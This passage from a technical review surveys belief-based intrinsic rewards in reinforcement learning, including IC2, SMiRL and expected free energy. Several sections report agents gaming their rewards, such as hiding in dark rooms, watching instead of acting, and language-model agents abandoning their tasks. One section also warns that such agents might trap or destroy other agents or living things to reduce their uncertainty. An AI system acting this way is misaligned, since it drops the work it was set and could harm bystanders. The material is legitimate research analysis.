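It also matters that the visitation is estimated within one episode. Rhinehart and colleagues mention averaging over several episodes as a possible extension that would take more computation. With that averaging, a tagger that freezes the particle wherever it is would produce a uniform visitation again over many episodes, because the particle would stop in a different cell each time. To score well, the tagger would have to freeze the particle in the same cell in every episode.

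### Tracking things the agent cannot move

In many sensing tasks the agent cannot affect what it observes, so the designer wants it to watch. In *Learning Q-network for Active Information Acquisition*, Jeong, Schlotfeldt and colleagues (2019) used the certainty reward to train a simulated robot to follow up to three moving targets. They assumed that the targets move independently of the robot's path, so maximizing information about the targets is the same as minimizing the entropy of the belief.

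The robot's belief about each target's position and velocity is a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which a Kalman filter updates after every measurement. The entropy of a Gaussian is half of log det Σ plus a constant, so the main part of the reward is −log det Σ, summed over the targets. At the start, each of the four numbers describing a target has a variance of 30, and log det Σ is 13.6. Reducing all four variances to 1 would bring log det Σ to 0. A second term penalizes large differences in uncertainty between targets, which discourages the robot from following one target and abandoning the others. A third term keeps the robot away from obstacles.

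A Q-network, which estimates the expected sum of future rewards for each action, learned to choose among 12 combinations of speed and turning rate. Jeong and colleagues compared three training methods with an existing planner that searches ahead using a model of the targets. The best was a Bayesian method that tracks uncertainty about each action's value. With a single target in an open field, it matched the planner after 13 practice runs, and with two and three targets it matched or beat the planner. The two standard methods, DQN and Double DQN, fell short of the planner with a single target.

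The score in these comparisons was the cumulative −log det Σ, which measures how certain the filter was, not how close its estimates were to the targets. Jeong and colleagues note that the estimate can quickly drift from the truth while the covariance stays small.

*Reinforcement Learning Trained Observer Control for Bearings-Only Tracking* (Ristic and Arulampalam, 2026) shows that choosing actions for their expected information can still lead to very large errors. The observer measures only the direction of a moving target, so it has to maneuver to find out how far away the target is. After its first leg, it picks one of 16 headings for the second. A standard method picks the heading expected to provide the most information. Over 5,000 simulated runs, this method had the lowest average error of any method, 2.24 units, but its worst error was 246 units, although the target started only 18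 to 26 units away. In such runs, the filter that estimates the target's position had diverged.

Their alternative is a learned policy with the reward −d_E^β · d_M^(1−β), where d_E is the true error and d_M is the error relative to the filter's reported uncertainty. d_M becomes large when the filter is confidently wrong. With β at 0.7, the average error was 2.34 units and the worst was 26. With β at 0.9, which gives d_M little weight, the worst error was 306. The worst error did not vary smoothly with β (it was 26 at 0.3 and 68 at 0.5), and one bad run in 5,000 is enough to determine it. The average d_M is more reliable evidence. It was 1.27 for the policy with β at 0.7 and 1.56 for the information-maximizing method.

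Both distances require the target's true position, which is available in a simulation. Using that position makes the reward depend on whether the belief is correct, which certainty alone does not show.

### Rewards for correct predictions

If the truth is available during training, the agent may not need an explicit belief. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) replaces negative entropy with a prediction reward. The agent guesses the unknown quantity at every step and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

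An agent that always guesses the likeliest of n answers has an expected reward of max b, the largest probability in its belief. Satsangi and colleagues derived the exact difference between negative entropy and this reward, after shifting the reward by a constant:

error = −H(b) − max b + log(e + n − 1)

The error is between 0 and log(e + n − 1) − 1 nats. The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

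Geometrically, negative entropy is a convex function of the belief, and the expected reward for each guess is a flat surface that, after the shift, touches it from below. With two answers, the surfaces touch it where the likelier answer has a probability of 0.73. Guesses with other rewards add more surfaces, and with enough of them the approximation error shrinks towards zero. One such option gives the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong, which amounts to abstaining. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) uses the same kind of approximation to solve ρPOMDPs with known models.

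For the plain right-or-wrong reward, the guarantee is fairly weak when there are many answers. The error is at most 0.31 nats with two answers but can reach 2.9 nats with 50, where entropy only ranges from 0 to 3.9 nats. The expected reward also doesn't depend on how probability is distributed among answers other than the most likely one. For example, a belief split evenly between two of four cells has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that gives half to one cell and a sixth to each of the others has 1.79 bits, but both have an expected reward of 0.5.

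Satsangi and colleagues built an agent on this idea, the deep anticipatory network, which has two neural networks. The Q network receives the history of actions and observations and chooses what to observe next. The M network receives the same history, including the new observation, and predicts the unknown quantity. The Q network receives a reward of 1 each time the M network predicts correctly. The M network learns from labeled data by supervised learning, and the two networks train together. The Q network learns to select observations that help the M network predict, and neither network has to represent a belief explicitly.

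One test of the design used recordings of people walking through a shopping mall. At each step, the agent chose one of ten cameras and predicted which of 2,500 cells a person was in. To keep the problem manageable, one pair of networks predicted the horizontal coordinate and another pair predicted the vertical one. On 500 test tracks, the agent was more accurate than both an agent that chose cameras at random and one rewarded for getting the person in view. A particle filter with learned motion rules and 1,500 particles earned less than half of the new agent's reward.

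In a second test, the agent uncovered an image of a handwritten digit one patch at a time and guessed the digit after each one. It averaged more than 10 correct guesses out of 12, so one or two patches were usually enough. An agent rewarded at every step learned faster than one rewarded only for its final guess, even when Satsangi and colleagues scored both on the final guess alone.

A team of agents can also use prediction rewards. *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020) has each agent make its own predictions, which removes the need to compute a joint belief while solving the problem. Switching to individual predictions may lose some value, but the paper gives a condition under which it loses none.

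A later formulation, *Apple* (2025), subtracts a prediction loss from the ordinary reward, and the loss can be graded instead of all-or-nothing. One option is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the correct answer. If the true chances are p and the agent's probabilities are b, the expected value of this part of the reward is

−H(p) − KL(p ‖ b).

The cross-entropy reward equals the certainty reward when the belief b is correct, but otherwise it also subtracts the KL divergence between the correct belief and b. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question earns −0.88 bits under either reward if it reports 70% confidence. If it reports 99% instead, the certainty reward rises to −0.08 bits, while the cross-entropy reward falls to −2.0 bits.

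This removes the incentive for false certainty, provided that someone can supply the correct answers. For IC2's learned latent states, nobody can.

### Rewarding each gain only once

A further possibility is to reward the drop in entropy from one step to the next. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore Hidden Kinematics for Articulated Object Manipulation*, did this with a robot arm that opens cabinets. A closed front can look the same whether it swings or slides, so the robot keeps 200 hypotheses about the joint and updates their weights as the part moves. Along with a reward for opening the part, it earns

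r = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁).

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards sum to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. Liu and colleagues prefer this reward to negative entropy because "each nat of information can be earned only once". With negative entropy, a robot that already knows the joint could keep collecting reward while standing still.

With discounting, the two rewards are closer than this suggests. For a discount factor γ and an endless task, the discounted sum of entropy drops is

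H(b₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ H(bₜ), with the sum starting at t = 1.

Apart from a constant, this is the certainty reward multiplied by 1 − γ, so on its own it ranks policies the same way. The remaining differences come from episodes that end and from how heavily the information reward is weighted relative to the task.

A KL reward differs more sharply, because a KL divergence is never negative. In the earlier example of two glimpses that disagree, the changes in entropy cancel, but the KL divergences between successive beliefs add up to 1.27 bits, so an agent could receive that much reward without becoming any more certain overall.

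Liu and colleagues found the same effect in their robot. They ranked training episodes by each reward and checked how often the final estimate of a door's axis was off by more than 10 degrees. Among the quarter of episodes with the lowest total entropy reward, 65% had such an error, compared with 9% of the top quarter. With the KL reward, the pattern was reversed, and 27% of the bottom quarter had such an error, compared with 94% of the top quarter. One cause was a routine step in which the filter resamples its hypotheses and resets their weights. This step produces a large divergence but no information.

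The effect on performance was smaller. On objects designed to look misleading, the robot succeeded 61.7% of the time with the entropy reward, 58.6% with the KL reward and 55.2% with a reward for moving the joint.

In the four-cell example, an entropy-drop reward would give the watcher 2 bits for its first look and nothing after that, because each jump of the particle adds as much entropy as the next look removes. The information-gain reward of Rhinehart and colleagues counts only the entropy that each look removes, so the watcher can collect it indefinitely.

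Other recent agents use the same idea. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) lowers the weight on the entropy drop from one match to the next, so that an agent explores early and later uses what it has learned. In *Exposure-Aware Informative Path Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a fleet of robots to map a potentially harmful field, such as smoke or radar. They do not discount future rewards, so the intermediate terms cancel exactly. How much a measurement reduces uncertainty depends on where a robot takes it, not on the value it finds. The robots can therefore choose between places that are about equally informative, and a second reward term steers them away from those with high exposure.

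The reward must depend on two successive beliefs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty*, considered an observer who wants to know, at the end of a run, what state a system started in. They proved that if a reward depends only on the current belief, its sum cannot always equal the negative of the final uncertainty.

The proof uses a system that starts in state 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first observation reveals the state, so the reward for the resulting belief must be 1 bit. The second observation adds no information and leaves the belief unchanged, so the reward for that same belief must now be 0, but no function of the belief can give both values.

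Shi and colleagues' conclusion that their problem cannot be reduced to a ρPOMDP holds only for a narrow version of the framework. Rewarding the entropy drop avoids the contradiction because the drop depends on two beliefs. A reward that depends on the current belief and the action can also avoid it, because these determine the expected drop as long as the belief covers both the system's present state and its initial one.

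Their own solution treats the final entropy as a single cost for the whole run. The gradient of the expected final entropy with respect to the policy's parameters θ is

E[ H(S₀ | y) · ∇ log P(y) ],

where S₀ is the initial state and y is the full sequence of observations and sensor choices. Training makes sequences that end in high uncertainty less likely. The method requires a known model of the system, and under certain assumptions about the policy it comes with a guarantee of convergence.

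In a test, three types of robot crossed a grid from different starting points, and the observer could query one of five sensors at a time. After ten steps in sample runs, the probability of the correct type was 0.94, 0.96 and 1.00 under the trained policy, compared with 0.93, 0.45 and 0.81 under the best of a set of random policies.

Later papers apply the same gradient to other questions. In *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026), the question is whether a system will stay safe for the next k steps. In *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025), the agent also controls the system and learns to complete a task while gathering enough information to tell whether it has succeeded.

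## Do agents paid for certainty bring their surroundings under control?

Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents on all five belief rewards and measured how often the agents brought the objects under control. Agents trained on IC2 did so most reliably, although its formula alone suggests that it should reward stopping the objects and hiding from them equally. Niche creation should, by its formula, teach an agent to bring moving objects to a stop, but its agents did worse than an agent choosing its actions at random. Information gain produced agents that watched the objects, as its formula suggests it should.

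### The environments and the measurements

TwoRoom comes in two sizes. The small one has 5 × 5 cells and two particles, and the agent sees the 3 × 3 cells around it. The large one has 15 × 15 cells, five particles and a 5 × 5 view. The particles start at random places in the busy room and bounce off its walls. The agent can move in four directions, do nothing, or "tag", which permanently stops a particle in view. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

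DefendTheCenter is a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The agent stands in a circular arena while monsters close in on it. It can turn left, turn right or shoot, but it cannot walk away or stand idle. In OneRoomCapture3D, the agent shares a large room with a bouncing box. The agent can freeze the box from nearby or pin it against a wall by standing close to it.

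The control metrics were the fraction of particles locked, the fraction of time the box was captured and the number of monsters killed. The visibility metrics measured how long the objects were in view. For TwoRoom and the box, Rhinehart and colleagues also computed the entropy of the objects' true positions over the episode. This is the most direct test of stabilizing because it comes from the simulator and doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. They had no such measure for DefendTheCenter, so they used the game's score.

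The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each control policy trained for 5 million steps. Every method had three training runs with different random seeds, and each trained policy then played 50 episodes. Fifty episodes are enough to measure one policy fairly well, but three runs give little information about how much training results vary.

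Two other intrinsic rewards served as comparisons: SMiRL's, applied here to camera images, and empowerment, an agent's estimated influence over what it will observe. A random agent served as the low baseline, and an "oracle" showed roughly what was achievable. In TwoRoom and the box room, the oracle was a script that had access to the true state and froze the nearest moving object. In DefendTheCenter, it was a PPO agent trained on the game's score.

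The table gives the average for each method. The second number in each cell is visibility, which is a percentage except in DefendTheCenter, where it is the average number of monsters in view.

| Agent | Small TwoRoom: locked / seen | Large TwoRoom: locked / seen | Box: captured / seen | Monsters: killed / in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% / 66% | 58% / 46% | 73% / 67% | 28.2 / 0.94 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% / 94% | 67% / 50% | 84% / 88% | 0 / 1.16 |
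| Niche creation | 50% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 1% | 10.0 / 0.75 |
| Certainty | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 16% | 7.2 / 0.92 |
| Information gain | 0% / 55% | 26% / 23% | 57% / 54% | 0.2 / 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 25% / 27% | 11% / 9% | 46% / 20% | 7.6 / 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 0% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 49% / 22% | 16.2 / 0.86 |
| Random | 61% / 28% | 27% / 14% | 54% / 16% | 14.2 / 0.90 |
| Oracle | 98% / 91% | 89% / 46% | 95% / 96% | 28.0 / 0.80 |

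### What each reward taught

The random agent locks a surprisingly high 61% of the particles in TwoRoom. One in six of its actions is a tag, so it makes about 17 attempts per episode, which is enough to lock that many in a 5 × 5 grid. An agent has to beat this figure to show that its reward produces control, and with most of the rewards, agents locked a smaller share.

Agents trained on information gain behaved as the formula predicts, most clearly in the small TwoRoom. They spent half their time looking at particles, about twice as much as the random agent, but locked none. They had learned to leave the particles alone, since a locked particle would provide no more information. In DefendTheCenter, the agent turned until a monster was close and then swung the camera back and forth around it. It killed 0.2 monsters per episode, compared with 14.2 for random play. The pattern was weaker in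 the large TwoRoom and the box room, where these agents saw the objects more often than the random agent but controlled them about equally often.

Rhinehart and colleagues report that SMiRL agents tended to hide and frequently stayed in the dark room, but the visibility figures are less clear. SMiRL agents saw the objects about as often as random agents did in the small TwoRoom and DefendTheCenter, slightly more often in the box room, and less often only in the large TwoRoom. They consistently exerted less control than the random agent.

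The agents that hid most thoroughly were trained on rewards that should have discouraged hiding. Certainty agents saw the particles 1% of the time in the small TwoRoom and never in the large one. Niche-creation agents never saw them in the large TwoRoom and saw the box 1% of the time. In DefendTheCenter, where an agent can't leave, the niche-creation agent shot the monsters visible at the start, then alternated between turning left and right, which kept its view on the area it had just cleared. It had the fewest monsters in view of any agent, including the oracle.

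Empowerment agents locked no particles in either version of TwoRoom. In DefendTheCenter they killed slightly more monsters than the random agent, but with three training runs that difference means little.

IC2 was the only reward whose agents beat random behavior on the control metric in all four environments. In the small TwoRoom, they nearly matched the oracle, and the entropy of the particles' positions fell to 0.22, compared with 1.19 for the random agent and 0.13 for the oracle. IC2 agents had the particles in view only two-thirds of the time, which is consistent with stopping them, because a stopped particle stays in place even when it is out of view. In DefendTheCenter, the IC2 agent kept turning in one direction and shot monsters as they came into view. It killed as many as the agent trained on the game's score and closed 90% of the gap in score between random play and that agent.

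The sum of niche creation and information gain did as well as IC2 or better in both sizes of TwoRoom and in time spent capturing the box, but its agent killed no monsters in DefendTheCenter. That result contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that both rewards led to a high degree of control in every environment. The more detailed discussion acknowledges that the agent behaved much like the information-gain agent in DefendTheCenter, perhaps because the information term outweighed the niche-creation term.

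The box shows the same tension in a milder form. The IC2 agent usually walked up to the box and froze it. The sum-reward agent usually pinned the box against the wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent at every step. A pinned box counts as "captured", so the sum-reward agent scored higher on that metric, 84% to 73%. It did much worse on the entropy of the box's position, with −0.06 against −0.96 for IC2. That was hardly better than the random agent's 0.12. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and lower still means less spread.) Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that a box that still moves a little keeps providing information. They also note that some of the sum reward's training runs went worse than others, which affected both figures.

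### Why did IC2 agents not hide?

On hiding, the experiments came out nearly the opposite of what the formulas predict.

Rhinehart and colleagues attribute IC2's better control to its exploration bonus, the entropy term it adds to niche creation. The two rewards differ only in that term, and adding it improved control in every environment, but this does not establish that exploration was the reason. All the control policies explored in the same way, through the randomness in how PPO chooses actions. Random actions already lock most of the particles in the small TwoRoom, so an agent has plenty of experience of tagging at the start of training. An explanation must account for why training on certainty reduced the share of locked particles from about 61% to 6%.

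The world model's beliefs about things out of view may explain why agents hide. With exact beliefs, hiding earns a poor certainty reward, so if a certainty agent settles where it sees nothing, either its training failed or its beliefs were sharper there. This could have happened if the model forgot particles it had not seen for a while, or confidently placed them in the wrong cells. The same error could have misled the niche-creation agent. When a particle leaves the view, the belief becomes vague for a time, which lowers both rewards, and an agent can prevent this by staying far away. IC2 doesn't penalize vagueness as such, so an IC2 agent has less reason to leave the busy room. While it is there, moving particles keep changing its beliefs, and it can stop these changes by tagging the particles.

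This account fits the figures, but it is a conjecture. The fluctuation of five-sample beliefs, suggested earlier as a reason for IC2 agents not to hide, would also lower the niche-creation reward, so it can't by itself explain why only one of the two agents hid. Timing may also matter, because the model and the policy learn together, and the policy could learn to avoid the busy room before the model has learned that anything moves in it.

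The finite length of the episodes does not help explain the result. In the earlier four-cell example, freezing the particle on step 2 instead of step 11 would cut the total IC2 penalty from about 29 bits to about 5, but an agent that never looked would still have no penalty. Finding particles quickly on a small grid reduces the IC2 penalty for tagging but does not make tagging the better choice.

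Nobody has tested any of these explanations directly. The closest evidence comes from plots by Rhinehart and colleagues, which track the rewards through the first 20 steps of selected episodes with the box. When the agent only looked at the box, every reward except certainty stayed fairly low. When it went over to trap the box, IC2 and niche creation fell at first and rose once the box was stuck. Freezing the box brought high values for everything except information gain. The learned rewards therefore favor freezing over watching, as expected from the formulas. An episode in which the agent hides would show whether the trained model's beliefs work as intended, but the plots don't include one. Comparing the model's belief about an unseen particle with an exact calculation would also help, and the small TwoRoom is simple enough for that.

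### How much control is this?

Every environment gave the agent a single action that removes the disturbance, whether by tagging, shooting or freezing. Rhinehart and colleagues deliberately sought partly visible environments with moving things that the agent can affect. They found few standard benchmarks that qualified, so they built TwoRoom and the box room and selected DefendTheCenter. These environments are a reasonable test of whether a reward can produce stabilizing behavior at all, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would do so in environments not chosen for the purpose.

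The paper opens with a more ambitious example, in which an agent looks for a wandering goat, builds a fence around it and finally builds a house to keep out the weather. None of the experiments required a plan like that. Pinning the box came closest, since the agent had to get into position, accepting a lower reward on the way, and then stay there.

The results in the large TwoRoom give reason for caution even about the simpler claim. IC2 agents locked 58% of the particles, but the entropy of the particles' positions was 3.13, compared with 3.32 for three other kinds of agent that locked none and 1.02 for the oracle. IC2 therefore made little difference there to entropy, the measure closest to the research's stated aim. One likely reason is that entropy is measured over the whole episode, and a particle that the agent stops late has already visited many cells. The random agent locked 27%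 of the particles but had slightly higher entropy than the agents that locked none, so the measure is also somewhat noisy or depends on more than locking.

In DefendTheCenter, the IC2 agent killed twice as many monsters as the random agent but had about as many in view (0.94 against 0.90), presumably because new monsters replaced the dead ones. The agent's score shows that its shooting was useful in the game, but the published measurements do not show that the arena became more predictable.

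Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with such rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because that would end its uncertainty about them. Without safeguards, an agent near living things might also learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce its future uncertainty more. The researchers ran no experiment with several learning agents, so this remains a prediction. The DefendTheCenter result makes it more plausible, because that agent learned to kill about 28 monsters per episode with no reward for killing, and the IC2 formula does not distinguish a monster from a bystander who moves unpredictably.

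### What has happened since

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of IC2 or tested its reward in a richer environment. The *Intrinsic Control* page from Rhinehart's laboratory at the University of Toronto lists IC2 and one related project, both from 2021. Recent work has mostly used beliefs for other purposes. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* adds a reward for lower belief entropy to an ordinary task reward. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) has nearly the opposite aim to IC2's, since it rewards an agent for variety in its actions and in the states and beliefs that follow.

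*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) shares several authors with IC2 but addresses hiding differently, by having two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward, and the Explore policy receives more reward the more surprised the Control policy is during its own turn. The pair trained in a set of rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, where the agent saw only a 5 × 5 window. An agent trained with SMiRL alone turned to face the wall or stayed in the dark rooms, which is clearer evidence of hiding than the IC2 comparison provides. When the Explore policy kept returning the agent to the lights, the Control policy learned to lock a door between the agent and the lights. This takes more steps than pressing "tag", but the lights keep flashing behind the door, so it is closer to well-organized hiding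 than to stabilizing.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024), a later study from Berseth's group, tested a surprise-minimizing agent with the whole environment in view. The study cites IC2 but did not rerun it. The agent caught butterflies that moved around a grid, since a caught butterfly no longer moves, but stood still in a maze where nothing moved. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) reuse both tests and argue that SMiRL avoids this inactivity only because its designers restrict it to unstable environments.

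Hugessen and colleagues also built an agent that chooses between minimizing and maximizing surprise. It compares the entropy H at the end of an episode with the entropy H_rand that a random agent produces, and prefers whichever goal gives the larger value of

|H − H_rand| / H_rand.

This is a sensible definition of control because it counts only changes that random behavior would not have brought about. Under this definition, what the agent learned depended on the setting. On a large grid with few butterflies, it learned to catch them. When butterflies were so dense that random movement caught most of them, it learned to avoid them, because that had more effect relative to random movement.

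The same study included simplified Atari games that were not selected for their level of entropy. In three of the five, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the game's score produced about as much entropy as a random one. Playing these games well evidently has little to do with making them predictable, so rewarding stability does little to help an agent learn them. These tests used the agent's observations rather than its beliefs about hidden things, but they are the best available indication of how IC2's results might carry over to environments chosen without it in mind.

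Results can also change with the training method. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did better in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, than in any other Atari game they tested. Hugessen and colleagues found that the surprise-minimizing agent scored zero in the same game. The two groups used different learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and their experiments also differed in other ways.

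In Wang (2026), *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, language-model agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation and earned a small extra reward when their predictions of the next observation improved. Their predictions became almost perfectly accurate, but their success at the tasks fell to nearly zero. Wang traced this collapse to a division step in the training algorithm. The algorithm compares several attempts at a task and divides the differences in reward by the spread within the group. When every attempt fails, the prediction reward accounts for most of the remaining differences, and the division magnifies it to full size however small its original weight. Changing that weight tenfold did not prevent the collapse, but removing the division brought the agents back to the level of those trained without the extra reward.

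## What does expected free energy pay for?

Belief-sharpening rewards depend only on an agent's beliefs. Expected free energy (EFE) also depends on which observations the agent should aim for, so a single score trades off reaching a goal against gaining information. An agent that uses EFE predicts the outcomes of several plans and favors the plan with the lowest score.

### From past observations to future ones

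Variational free energy, the loss that trains the world model, scores a belief q(s) about the hidden state against an observation o that the agent already has:

F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[ln p(o | s)]

These are the two terms of the world model's training loss, called complexity (the KL divergence) and accuracy here. In the earlier example of an even belief and a 90% reliable glimpse of the object, moving the belief to 0.9 adds 0.37 nats of complexity and leaves 0.33 nats of inaccuracy. The total, 0.69 nats, equals the surprise of the glimpse. Ignoring the glimpse would add no complexity but would leave 1.20 nats of inaccuracy.

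A plan u is a fixed sequence of actions, which active-inference papers often call a policy. Its observations lie in the future, so the agent averages over the ones its model predicts:

G(u) = E[ln q(s, θ | u) − ln p̃(o, s, θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the world model, and p̃ is a biased model of the future, in which preferred observations are likely. The preference prior p̃(o) carries the bias, and the agent's own beliefs supply the rest. G(u) then splits into three terms, as Mazzaglia and colleagues set out:

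G(u) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, u) ‖ q(s | u))] − E[KL(q(θ | s, o, u) ‖ q(θ))]

The first term, the preference cost, is high when the plan leads to observations that the preference prior makes unlikely. The other two are the epistemic terms, which lower the score. Salience is the information the plan is expected to provide about the hidden state, and novelty is the information it is expected to provide about the parameters.

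Many papers write the preference prior as P(o), which is also the symbol for the model's probability of an observation. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that this double meaning hides inconsistencies. An agent's predictions change with everything it observes, while its preferences usually stay fixed, so a derivation that substitutes one for the other is generally wrong.

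### Staying or looking

Suppose the agent can stay where it is and see a blank image, or look and get the 90% reliable glimpse. The preference prior gives the blank image a probability of 0.37 and each of the two possible glimpses 0.30, with the remaining 0.03 for anything else. The preference term is therefore −ln 0.37 = 1.0 nats for staying and −ln 0.30 = 1.2 nats for looking. Staying reveals nothing, but looking provides 0.37 nats of information about the object. If the agent already knows its model's parameters, novelty is zero, and the expected free energy is 1.0 for staying and 1.2 − 0.37 = 0.83 for looking. Looking scores better because its expected free energy is lower, even though the prior favors the blank image.

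Agents often choose plans at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−ζG), where ζ is a precision parameter. With ζ at 1, the agent looks 54% of the time, and with ζ at 10, 84%. Raising ζ makes the agent pick the better plan more reliably but doesn't change how the plans rank.

The same score has a second standard reading, as risk plus ambiguity (leaving novelty aside):

G(u) = KL(q(o | u) ‖ p̃(o)) + E[H(p(o | s))]

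Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observation when the state is known, so it measures how noisy the agent's senses are. The table adds a third plan, in which the agent looks through a broken sensor that reads left or right at random. All figures are in nats.

| Plan | Preference cost | Information | Risk | Ambiguity | EFE |
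|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Look, 90% reliable | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Look, broken sensor | 1.2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.2 |

The names "risk" and "ambiguity" can mislead. The blank image reveals nothing but has no ambiguity, because the agent knows exactly what it will see. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) describes ambiguity as a penalty on plans expected to bring uninformative observations, which is true of the broken sensor but not of the blank image. In this reading, the benefit of looking comes from lower risk, because a plan with varied observations can more closely match a spread-out preference prior.

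### When the readings agree

The two readings are equal when the preferences concern observations and the agent's later beliefs are exact Bayesian updates. They can differ when those beliefs are approximate.

Expected free energy can also be defined with preferences over states instead of observations. The risk is then KL(q(s | u) ‖ p̃(s)), and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) treats the result as a distinct cost function. If both versions use the same observation rule, the risk over states is never smaller than the risk over observations. The difference matters for things out of view. Suppose the agent should prefer the object to be in the left half, with a probability of 0.9, but considers both halves equally likely. The risk over states is 0.51 nats wherever the agent is, but no preference over images of the empty room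 can express a preference about an object next door.

Nuijten and de Vries place preferences only on observations because a learned latent state has no preset meaning, so a designer doesn't know which latent states to prefer. Preferences over states may still seem better for an agent that should keep order in places it isn't observing.

One also cannot simply translate between the two kinds. Champion and colleagues found a single definition from which all four common formulas for EFE follow, but it allows only preferences over observations that some preference over states could produce. With the 90% reliable glimpse, for example, even an agent certain to have the object on the left would see "left" only 90% of the time, so the definition rules out a 99% preference for seeing "left". They also had no justification for this definition. Another definition has a known justification but yields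 only two of the four formulas, one of which is risk over states plus ambiguity.

### The preference scale is an exploration weight

Designers who add a curiosity bonus to a reward have to choose its weight. In expected free energy (EFE), the scale of the preferences sets this weight. There is no separate weight parameter, since preferences and information are both in nats. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) note in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that EFE's supporters count this as an advantage over ad hoc bonuses.

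If we triple the log-preferences in the example, the expected negative log-preference is 3.0 nats for staying and 3.6 for looking. The expected information gain from looking is still 0.37, so its expected free energy is 3.23, and the agent stays because 3.0 is lower. Normalizing the new preferences shifts both expected free energies by the same constant, so we can ignore it. The blank image now has a preferred probability of 0.48 and each glimpse 0.26, compared with 0.37 and 0.30 before. This fairly modest change is enough to stop the agent from looking. The agent switches to staying when the multiplier on the log-preferences reaches 0.37 / 0.2 = 1.85.

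Nuijten and de Vries state the general rule. If r(o) is a reward and the preference prior is proportional to exp(r(o)/τ), then multiplying the whole score by τ gives

−E[r(o)] − τ × (expected information).

Multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number doesn't change how the plans rank, so choosing the temperature τ is the same as choosing the weight of an exploration bonus. Tripling the log-preferences sets τ to one third.

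Expressing the weight in nats makes it easier to interpret. In Nuijten and de Vries's agent, the preference for the goal over other observations is about 7 nats, far more than the information available in a single step. Information can still determine the agent's behavior early on. If every plan within the agent's horizon misses the goal, all of them score equally on preference, and the agent chooses the most informative one whatever the preference's scale. The scale matters once plans differ in both preference and information. One value worked for all four of their control tasks, but Nuijten and de Vries expect the right value to change on larger problems, because the information terms grow with the number of latent and observed dimensions and the preference does not.

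### Why EFE is not an ordinary reward

An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action, but the information an action brings also depends on what the agent already believes. After the first glimpse, the agent's belief is 0.9, and a second glimpse of the same quality should bring only 0.15 nats. The score for looking therefore rises from 0.83 to 1.05, and staying is now better, even though the action is the same and the object may not have moved.

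The usual method for computing long-term value works backwards through the states, giving each one a single value. For EFE, that recursion has to run over beliefs:

G(b) = min over a of { C(b, a) − I(b, a) + E[G(b′)] }

C is the preference cost of action a under belief b, I is the expected information, and b′ is the belief after the next observation. This has the form of a ρPOMDP, the 2010 framework for belief-dependent rewards. A recursion over beliefs is much harder to solve than one over states, because even two possible states allow infinitely many beliefs.

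The recursion also lets later actions depend on what the agent has observed by then, while G(u) scores a fixed sequence. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) illustrates the difference with a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. Say the short route scores 0.5 if the agent takes the open passage and 4 if it takes the blocked one, and a safe detour scores 1.5, where lower is better. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" both average 2.25, so an agent that compares fixed plans takes the detour. An agent that can enter, look and then choose scores 0.5. Replanning after every step doesn't help the first agent, because it never enters the short route and so never sees which passage is open.

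Adding up information along a plan raises a similar problem. Nuijten and de Vries's planner for learned models computes the information about the parameters separately for each step, using the agent's present uncertainty. In the earlier example with a single feature, a first visit to a new region brings 0.35 nats and a second would bring 0.20, but the planner counts 0.35 twice. It therefore overrates plans that stay in one unfamiliar region. Nuijten and de Vries expect an objective that scores the whole trajectory jointly to explore more efficiently.

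### Does the free-energy principle lead to EFE?

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes expected free energy (EFE) as "a fairly universal objective function". De Vries and colleagues list two established methods as special cases of EFE. Removing the epistemic terms gives KL control, which steers predicted states towards preferred ones. Removing the risk term gives Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments only for the information they provide.

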